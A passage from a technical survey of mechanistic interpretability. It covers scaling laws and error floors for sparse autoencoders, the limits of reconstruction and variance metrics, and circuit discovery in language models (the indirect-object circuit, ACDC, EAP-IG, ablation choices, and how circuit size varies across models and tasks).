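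Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it sets k directly. Earlier autoencoders for language models kept every positive score and minimised ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The second term, a constant times the sum of the scores, pushes most scores to zero but also shrinks the rest. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues instead gave each latent its own threshold, so the number of active latents varies between tokens and k is an average.

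The whole list therefore has size n, and the part in use on one token has size k.

### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with different values of n and k on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. The error followed the formula

L(n,k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here L is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than the average. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the list grows. The exponent α(k) determines how fast it shrinks, and A(k) sets its scale. The second term, B(k), does not depend on n at all. Their fitted constants, with natural logarithms, give

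A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

As with any power law, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α(k)) times as many latents:

| Active latents k | Exponent α(k) | Growth in the list that halves the reducible error | Floor B(k) | Total error with a million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | about 770 times | 22% | 47% |
| 32 | 0.16 | about 71 times | 20% | 36% |
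| 128 | 0.22 | about 23 times | 18% | 28% |

With 32 active latents and a million in the list, the reducible error is about 16% and the floor is about 20%. A list of 71 million latents would cut the reducible error to 8% and the total to 28%. Bringing the total to within 10% of the floor would take roughly 340 billion latents, if the formula still held at that size. A longer list cannot remove the floor while k stays fixed. Activating more latents lowers the floor slowly, but the formula stops applying as k approaches d, because d independent directions can reproduce any activation exactly.

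Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family at k = 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

The floor is a feature of the curve fitted to the sizes tested. Gao and colleagues did not expect one, because an infinitely long list could contain a direction for every possible activation, and a single active latent could then reproduce any of them. Such a list would be a lookup table that explained nothing. Gao and colleagues included the floor because the formula fitted much worse without it.

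The exponent depends strongly on whether the fit includes an error floor. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves with and without a floor to three layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B. With a floor, the exponents at 50 active latents were 0.38 to 0.40, so halving the error above the floor takes about six times as many latents. Without a floor, the exponents were 0.12 to 0.23, so halving the whole error takes between 20 and 320 times as many. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents of 0.12 to 0.18, without a floor, for autoencoders that describe whole scientific abstracts.

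### From reconstruction error to behaviour

A small error in an activation can matter a great deal to the model's output, and a large one may not matter at all. To find out, researchers replace the activations in one layer with their reconstructions, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They often report the share of the loss recovered:

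recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting every number in the activation to zero. This raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2 and rises to 12 with zeros. An autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of that increase still raises the loss by 0.18, or 9% of its original value.

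The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss. They considered it more informative to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted, which was 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The widely repeated figure of a tenth therefore describes training compute, not the share of GPT-4's abilities that survived. Gao and colleagues had to stop training the autoencoder early for lack of compute, and more training would have lowered the loss. The figure also comes from replacing a single layer, and replacing every layer would have raised the loss.

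Later results on the recovered share are slightly higher, though for a much smaller model. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 99.1% to 99.3% with lists of 65,536 latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 98.4% to 98.9% with a list of about the same size and about 86 active latents. The models and layers differ, so these figures do not show that the newer autoencoders are better than the one for GPT-4.

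Both papers also show that two autoencoders can be at almost the same point on the size–error curve while the latents of one match human concepts much better. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a hundredfold increase in training data raised the recovered share only from 98.4% to 98.9%, while a measure of absorption rose from 2.6% to 12%. Absorption happens when a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, changing how the encoder scores latents left reconstruction almost the same but raised the accuracy of classifying texts with a single latent from 67% to 81%.

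Gemma Scope 2 covers all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its lists contain from about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active latents. McDougall and colleagues found that longer lists and more active latents reduced error without much effect on how well another language model could describe what each latent responds to. They also found that, at similar reconstruction errors, the loss rose more when they replaced the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) than when they replaced the output of one attention or MLP block.

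### Variance explained can hide errors

Many papers report the variance explained, which is one minus the normalised error. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this number can be almost meaningless. In many language models, a few activations contain enormous values, which attention heads use as a default target when they have nothing relevant to attend to. A single direction can therefore account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction accurately then scores close to 100%, however poorly it reconstructs the rest.

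The sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction. If that direction accounts for a share w of all variance, the reported error understates the error outside it by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), or 890 for this model. Across the models tested, autoencoders with 64 active latents missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

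The distortion depends on how one prepares the activations. Gao and colleagues first scaled every activation to the same length, which reduces the factor from 10.9 to 1.03 for OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, so their scaling law is probably not much affected. For Gemma Scope 2 the typical factor is 2.1, so an autoencoder with a reported error of 10% would miss about 21% of everything outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cut the remaining error by a third with the same number of active latents, because the standard autoencoder had used nearly all of them on that direction whenever an enormous value occurred.

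### Describing the latents adds error

A latent is only useful as an explanation if somebody can describe what it responds to, and that description can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well on a common test because it covers all those cases, but it also covers many texts where the latent is inactive. This problem gets worse as the number of latents grows and they become more specific.

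They therefore tested a complete explanation of a GPT-2 layer. A program described each latent by short patterns of tokens, with gaps allowed. They then calculated each latent's strength from these patterns alone, rebuilt the layer's activations and ran the rest of GPT-2 on them. The result was better than predicting each token from the one before it, though that is a low standard for a language model. It improved with longer lists of latents and fewer active latents. The patterns were much simpler than an English description could be, so the test measures how much such patterns capture, not how much a person could understand.

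### The cost in bits

If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, then identifying the active latents in one layer takes log₂(32,768 choose 32) ≈ 362 bits per token. Storing their strengths at 8 bits each adds 256 bits, for a total of about 620. The layer's 768 raw activations take 6,144 bits at the same precision, about ten times as much.

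Most of that saving comes from accepting error. According to Shannon's theory of lossy compression, ½ log₂(1/D) bits per number are always enough for a normalised squared error of D. The GPT-2 autoencoder that Ayonrinde and colleagues studied recovered 93% of the variance, so D = 0.07, and 1,473 bits are enough for 768 numbers. The autoencoder's description took up to 1,405 bits, or about 1,100 if the 65 active latents are encoded as a set. The lower figure saves roughly a quarter of the bits at equal error, compared with three quarters or more against the raw numbers at full precision. The autoencoder's main advantage is that people may be able to understand its directions, whereas Shannon's codes are unreadable.

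The list costs far more than the description of any one token. Twelve lists of 32,768 directions with 768 numbers each contain 302 million numbers, while GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. The autoencoders that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides for every layer of seven newer models allow the same comparison:

| Model | Latents per layer | Numbers in all the lists | Parameters in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
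| GPT-2 small | 32,768 | 302 million | 124 million |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32,768 | 1.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 9.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81,920 | 26.8 billion | 27 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131,072 | 12.9 billion | 30 billion |

The last model is a mixture of experts, which has many parameters but uses only some of them on each token. For the other models, the lists are about as long as the network or longer. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so a list of more than 12d latents contains more numbers than the layer it describes. These counts include only the directions. The encoder that selects the active latents contains as many numbers again, and neither the directions nor the encoder describes how the latents in one layer produce those in the next.

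It may be possible to store the directions more compactly. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restricts how many learned numbers each direction may contain. For Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 numbers, it tested limits of 7, 50 and 200, which shorten the list by factors of 73, 10 and 2.6. Error grew smoothly as the limit tightened. If the tenfold reduction also worked for GPT-2, its lists would shrink to about 30 million numbers, well below the size of the model. But a person would still have to learn the same number of latents.

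### Choosing the length of the list

Reconstruction error and sparsity alone always favour a longer list. According to the fitted law for GPT-4, these combinations of n and k all have an error of 35%:

| Active latents k | Latents needed in the list | Bits per token, with 8-bit strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 90,000 | 2,400 |
| 64 | 270,000 | 1,400 |
| 32 | 1.3 million | 790 |
| 16 | 14 million | 460 |
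| 8 | 600 million | 280 |

The first and last rows differ ninefold in bits per token and nearly 7,000-fold in the length of the list, though the last row is a large extrapolation.

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed MDL-SAE, a method that chooses the length of the list by the minimum description length principle. Among autoencoders that reach a required accuracy, it selects the one with the shortest total description, so it favours a longer list only if that list shortens the descriptions of activations enough to reduce the total. When they tested it on images of handwritten digits, very long lists tended to contain whole memorised digits, and short ones contained small fragments. The shortest total description came from a list of intermediate length, whose latents represented recognisable pen strokes.

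The best length for the list of directions depends on how many tokens it is used to describe and whether the total description length includes the list itself. Suppose each direction contains 10,000 numbers of 8 bits. Moving from the third row of the table to the fourth adds about 12.5 million directions, or a trillion bits, and saves about 330 bits per token. The longer list therefore reduces the total only after about three billion tokens. That is very little text for a language model but an enormous amount for a person, so the best list for compression may be much longer than the best list for a human reader.

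### Splitting

As a list of latents grows, a latent for a general concept often splits into several more specific ones. A latent for mathematical text might become separate latents for algebra, geometry and statistics. McDougall and colleagues include this among the open problems for Gemma Scope 2, because the number of latents is then a poor measure of how many concepts the network has.

Splitting one latent into four equally common ones adds about two bits each time one of them is active. It also adds three directions, which take 18,432 bits to describe at GPT-2's width. The split shortens the total description only if the better fit saves more bits than the split adds. MDL-SAE therefore penalizes splits that bring little benefit, but does not rule them out.

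Splitting may be harmless, or even useful, if the network really does distinguish algebra from geometry. But an ordinary autoencoder drops the general latent when it adds the specific ones. Matryoshka training requires the first part of the list of latents to reconstruct activations without the rest. This encourages the autoencoder to keep general latents alongside specific ones, so a reader can stop at whatever level of detail they need. McDougall and colleagues use this method but treat it as an open question whether it solves the problem.

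### Why some error persists

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) showed that much of the missing part of each activation is not random noise, so it matters more that no latent describes it. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error and over 90% of the variation in its size. Longer lists of latents mostly had high error on the same texts as shorter ones. The half of the error that the function could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 as the list grew tenfold.

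The percentage of variance missed can also understate the error's effect on the model's behaviour. Zaher and colleagues cite an experiment by Wes Gurnee in which replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. So either the missing part includes information that the model uses, or the reconstruction adds something misleading.

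#### Concepts that are too rare

Some of the reconstruction error comes from concepts that the autoencoder does not yet have latents for. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. A concept tended to get its own latent if it appeared in the training text more often than about once per N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. By this rule, an autoencoder needs about a billion working latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

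A training problem caused part of the shortfall. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents still activated after training. With their own methods, only 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent autoencoder had stopped activating. Even when a concept has no latent of its own, other latents may carry some information about it. For example, latents for London, local government and the letters of a name may together approximate the right activation. But an auditor who looks for a single latent for a rare and dangerous concept could easily conclude that the model doesn't have the concept.

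#### Concepts that need many latents

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines a less obvious cause. It uses "feature" to mean a concept in the network, as opposed to a latent in the autoencoder. Some features are a single direction that is either present or absent. Others vary continuously, such as a position around a circle, and form a manifold. An autoencoder can cover a circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents. As latents are added, each is active on a smaller arc and the loss keeps falling slightly.

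Suppose feature i occurs with probability p_i and the autoencoder spends n_i latents on it. The total loss is then

Σ p_i · L_i(n_i)

where L_i is the loss on that feature. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and the best strategy is to cover features in order of frequency. If p_i falls in proportion to 1/i^(1+a), the loss falls as N^(−a) for a list of N latents. This produces a power law like the one Gao and colleagues measured, and the list finds N features.

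The result changes if the features are manifolds whose loss falls only gradually, as n_i^(−b). When b is smaller than a, adding more latents to common features reduces the loss more than starting on rare ones. The number of features found then grows as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, using ten times as many latents yields only 5.4 times as many features, and the most common feature alone takes up about 30% of the list, however long it gets. In one simulation, a single common manifold among otherwise simple features took up so many latents that a list of 100 million covered only 3 million features.

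Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave like this, because nobody has measured a and b for a real network. Their own experiments provide evidence against it. When they let points vary in distance from the centre as well as position around it, which may be more realistic, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents early on, so such features would not take up much of the list of latents.

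#### Curved layers

Zaher and colleagues tested whether the geometry of a model's activations can predict how fast the error falls as the list grows. They measured the errors of all 844 autoencoders Google had released for the residual stream of two Gemma 2 models, covering 68 layers. For each layer, they also estimated the dimension and curvature of the surface on which the activations lie.

In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the fitted exponent, and for 87% when each layer was predicted from the others. Geometry changes with depth, so curvature might simply indicate a layer's depth. When whole blocks of neighbouring layers were held out to test this, predictions from dimension and curvature still accounted for 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any formula based on depth alone.

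They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces that varied dimension and curvature independently, since the two are closely related in real models. The autoencoders had 256 to 4,096 latents, with 32 active. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as latents were added, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error remaining at 4,096 latents, and dimension for 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

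This is good evidence that curvature increases the number of straight directions needed to describe activations. The evidence for a true error floor is weaker. Most Gemma layers had autoencoders of only two sizes, which is too few to fit a floor, and the six layers with more sizes show only the expected order. The largest autoencoders had also received less training relative to their size, which can look like a floor.

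Gao and colleagues noted that an infinite list of latents has one direction that points almost exactly at any given activation. Zaher and colleagues argue that with few active latents, some error would remain on a curved surface even with an infinite list, because k directions span only a flat space. This does not follow, because the autoencoder can choose a different set of k directions for every activation. However, curvature and dimension can make the list needed for a small error impossibly long. The estimated dimension at the six Gemma layers was between 15 and 26. Covering a 20-dimensional surface with one active latent per point takes about 1,000 times as many latents each time the squared error halves.

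### Does the list describe the network?

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can have equally low error but learn different latents, depending on their random starting points. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which only about 30% of latents matched between two runs on Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the loss had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

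Much of the disagreement over the most important latents comes from the enormous values described earlier, because many different combinations of latents can add up to the same dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction first, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents matched in the affected models, but the share that matched across the whole list stayed between 44% and 68%.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. The resulting latents scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers. Interpretable latents are therefore not by themselves evidence that a network has learned the corresponding concepts.

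This is probably because a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "dog" always produces a similar activation, an autoencoder can learn a latent for "dog", and a description of that latent will score well even though the network does nothing useful with the word. Automated tests check whether a description predicts when a latent is active, and descriptions of simple patterns pass easily. Showing that a latent matters to a trained network requires changing the latent's strength and checking whether the output changes as expected.

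## Circuits, their size and their completeness

Circuits describe how one layer's activations produce the next, which sparse autoencoders leave out. Researchers represent the network as a graph whose nodes are usually its attention heads and MLPs. Every component takes as input the sum of all earlier outputs, so the graph has an edge from each component to every component in later layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which give 32,491 edges when each head's three inputs are counted separately. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is thought to carry out one task.

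### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other, and the model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

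The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group detects that "John" occurs twice. Another keeps the last heads in the chain, called name movers, from attending to the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by ablating every head outside it. They replaced each head's output with that head's average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This average no longer shows which name is repeated, but it keeps the information the sentences share, such as that a name comes next.

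Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference after such an ablation. Wang and colleagues ask three things of a circuit:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every subset K of C, so the circuit and the model still match after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every head v in C there is some subset K of the other heads for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large, so every head matters at least in some situation.

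Completeness is necessary because networks contain backup components. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, which copy the name only when the regular ones are missing. A circuit without these backups would still be faithful, because they do almost nothing in normal operation. But if we delete the regular name movers from both the model and the circuit, the model's backups take over and the circuit fails. Someone who relied on that circuit to switch off a behaviour would fail, because the backups would keep producing it.

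Completeness can't be fully checked in practice, because that would mean testing every subset of a circuit's heads. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and testing one per second would take about two years. Each additional head doubles the number, so 189 heads have about 8 × 10⁵⁶ subsets. Researchers can test only some of them, so a circuit that passes may still fail on a subset nobody tried. Wang and colleagues' circuit did better than a simpler faithful one but failed their hardest tests, so it is known to be incomplete.

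Naming 26 heads out of 144 takes about 95 bits. This description is short because it only points to parts of the network. Running the circuit also requires the heads' parameters, about 5 million in total, and the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of each layer's parameters. Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLPs when testing the circuit, and in a separate test the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

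### How researchers rank and remove edges

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. ACDC, a method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search. It starts with the whole graph and tries deleting one edge at a time, replacing the value that flows along the edge with the value from a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with different names. It then measures the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the reduced one. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If deleting the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge out.

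A larger τ gives a smaller circuit with a larger error. Many small increases can add up, so τ does not limit the total error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the final divergence was more than 100 times τ for every model.

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge. Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effect of all edges at once from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, so multiplying it by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations estimates the effect of swapping them. The estimate is poor if the output responds unevenly between the two. EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient over several steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. In the notation of Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, the score of an edge from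 u to v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ are the clean and corrupted inputs, zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on them, L is the measure of performance, and m is the number of steps, usually 5.

Keeping the k edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, gives a circuit of any chosen size. The usual measure of its faithfulness is the share of performance recovered:

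recovered = (score of circuit − score on corrupted input) / (score of full model − score on corrupted input)

Plotting this share against k gives a size–faithfulness curve. Like the other curves, it gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness, and that limit can be well above the true minimum. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so when the network needs either of two edges but not both, it may score both as unimportant. For Pythia models above 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

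### What the last few percent cost

Measurements from September 2026 give an unusually full curve for the indirect-object task. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 small in two ways on the same billion tokens. One copy received ordinary training. The other received adversarial training, in which an attacker repeatedly nudges the numbers that represent each token in whatever direction hurts the model most, and the model learns to withstand this. Both copies still chose the right name in over 99% of sentences. EAP-IG circuits recovered the following shares of their performance:

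| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 13% | −9% |
| 256 | 0.8% | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 1.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 12% | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 25% | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 49% | 98% | 99% |

A negative share means that the circuit did worse than the model does on corrupted input.

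The standard model first reached 90% at 4,000 edges and 95% at 16,000, while the adversarially trained model reached them at 1,000 and 2,000. Halving the missing share from 10% to 5% therefore took four times as many edges in the standard model and twice as many in the adversarially trained one. If the missing share fell as a power of the number of edges, the exponents would be 0.5 and 1, respectively.

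Two points on such a coarse grid do not establish a law. The standard model's circuit could first reach 90% anywhere between 2,000 and 4,000 edges, and 95% anywhere between 8,000 and 16,000, so the growth could be anything from twofold to eightfold. For the adversarially trained model, it could be anything from almost nothing to fourfold. The standard model's curve is also not shaped like a power law. Doubling the edges from 512 to 1,000 halved the missing share to 13%, the next eightfold increase reduced it only to 9%, and one more doubling cut it to 2%. The 4,000 figure depends on a single percentage point, because 2,000 edges already recovered 89%.

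The adversarially trained model's curve even falls, from 97% at 2,000 edges to 92% when the next 2,000 edges in the ranking are added. This can happen when some edges work against the right answer and others that would offset them are still missing. A user who wanted a circuit that stayed above 95% as it grew would need 8,000 edges rather than 2,000.

The evidence that adversarially trained models have smaller circuits is stronger than the evidence for how much smaller they are. All four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. With a different training text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% and 8,000 to reach 95%, while the adversarially trained model again needed 1,000 and 2,000. The smaller circuits may come with a loss of other abilities, since adversarial training lowered the score on a task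 about comparing years from 0.67 to 0.44.

The growth looks milder when measured in bits. Specifying which of the standard model's edges are in the circuit takes about 17,500 bits at 90% and 32,500 at 95%, a 1.9-fold increase. The second figure is close to one bit per edge in the graph, the most needed to specify any set of edges. At that point the circuit contains about half the network's edges, so it simplifies the network very little.

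Elimadi also trained sparse autoencoders on both models. The autoencoder for the adversarially trained model had 2.65% less reconstruction error and 26% fewer active latents on the task. Yet the adversarially trained model needed more edges than the standard one to recover 70% of its performance, and the same number to recover 85%. A model whose activations are easier to describe therefore does not necessarily have a smaller circuit.

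### Circuit size in larger models

A task such as copying a word stays the same however large the model is, so its circuit might grow more slowly than the model. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models on this kind of task. Each prompt contained six random words, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. They used ACDC to extract 15 circuits per model from prompts with words of different frequencies.

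The share of edges kept fell from 29–32% in the smallest model to 2.5–3.2% in the largest. Multiplying the average share by the size of each graph gives the number of edges:

| Model | Edges in the graph | Average share kept | Edges kept | Bits to name them | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 1,200 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,400 | 6,200 | 0.28 |
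| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,500 | 21,000 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 4,400 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,300 | 14,800 | 0.50 |

The divergences are for the circuits that the researchers used to choose τ for each model.

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grew 20-fold, the graph 61-fold and the circuit 5.5-fold. The circuit grew too, so its falling share of the graph mostly reflects the graph's faster growth. The graph's size depends on the numbers of layers and heads, not directly on the number of parameters. Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410m, and its circuit is about a quarter as large.

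Based on these figures, the circuit appears to grow more slowly than the model, but the error, measured by KL divergence, also roughly doubled from 0.24 to 0.50. Reducing it to 0.24 in the largest model would take more edges. It is unclear how many more, because the researchers chose a separate τ for each model, and moving to the next τ on their list changed a circuit's size two- to threefold. The smallest model also could not do the task reliably, with an accuracy of 30% to 67%. Edges are also not equivalent across models, because an edge carries 512 numbers in Pythia-70m and 2,048 in Pythia-1.4b.

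Counts of attention heads show the same trend. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that list a dozen labeled sentences, such as "foo" after a pleasant remark and "bar" after a complaint, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. They counted the heads in Qwen3 models whose removal made the right label measurably less likely, and found 70 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 48 at 1.7 billion, 89 at 4 billion and 103 at 8 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grew 13-fold and the number of these heads about 1.5-fold. The counts include only heads with a detectable effect when removed alone, so they may miss heads that can replace one another.

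Each of these measurements covers one narrow task. A larger model can do more tasks, so an explanation of the whole model may grow quickly even if the circuit for each task grows slowly.

### The choice of ablation

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on what the test does to the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in designing the test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what to put in place of the removed values, which tokens to ablate at, whether to destroy the right signal or restore it, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

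These choices change what the experiment tests. With Wang and colleagues' averages, for example, the ablated heads still indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zeros instead, the circuit would have to determine both that a name comes next and which name it is. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and that small changes in method can give very different scores for the same circuit.

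The accuracy of the copying circuits in Pythia depended heavily on what replaced the missing edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used values from corrupted inputs, the circuits in all but the smallest model kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. With averages, accuracy was between 14% and 68%. With zeros, it fell to near chance in the larger models.

A looser test can also make a circuit seem smaller than it is. Many studies find a set of edges but test it by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the set. The tested circuit is then much larger than the reported one. For the Pythia circuits, keeping the extra edges raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

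Gao and Gao encountered a similar problem with their circuit for labelling sentences in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. They kept 67 named heads and ablated the others at the last token, where the model produces its answer. When they replaced the ablated heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text, the model preferred the wrong label, and keeping the named heads worked no better than keeping 67 random heads or none. Those averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs that the test could not distinguish good circuits from bad ones. When they used values from similar prompts instead, an extended set of 79 heads kept between 50% and 60% of the model's preference for the right label, clearly more than random sets did.

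They later added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were ordinary words, for a total of 189. This circuit outperformed the intact model. Gao and Gao measure the preference by the margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels:

| Heads kept at the last token | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
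| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao take this as evidence that the circuit is complete within the layers that contribute most. But by Wang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which counts deviations in either direction, the 189 heads match the model less well than the 79 do, and even less well than no heads. The 189 heads do better than the model because many of the omitted heads are what Gao and Gao call brakes, which push against the most recently seen label. An explanation without the brakes therefore misses part of how the model behaves. When the labels were ordinary words, the 189 heads matched the model much better, reproducing 94% of the part of the margin that depends on the examples in the prompt.

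The circuit is also not minimal in the everyday sense, because not every part is necessary. Removing any one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14. No head contributed more than 0.2 directly, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. When the researchers changed the new sentence so that the other label became correct, 14 heads accounted for half of the change in the output and 46 for 80%. A description that names only a few heads would therefore leave out most of this behaviour.

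### One task, several circuits

A circuit for a task may work only for the prompts used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (May 2026) made 32 variants of four common tasks, changing the grammar, the number of people or the kind of names but not the task itself. They reported results for 136 pairs of variants in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

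In one task, the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit found with questions about the first box recovered 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth box. To cover both cases, we would need to add the edges of the circuit found with questions about the eighth box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, and 41% of the edges in either circuit were in both, so the combined circuit would be about 42% larger than either one alone.

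A single circuit can also cover two mechanisms and still be small and score well, so neither its size nor its score is evidence that it describes one coherent process. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit, again with 5% of the edges. It recovered 92% of the performance on addition and 70% on boxes, at least as much as the circuits found for each task separately. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both.

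Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found circuits for individual sentences in which GPT-2 small has to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Since the number of possible sentence patterns is unlimited, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

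But circuits with different edges can still use the same mechanism. In the Pythia experiments, ACDC found different circuits for rare and common words, yet the edges that seemed specific to one group of words helped almost as much with the others. A core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edge overlap alone is therefore weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion. The failed transfers in Rai and colleagues' study are stronger evidence.

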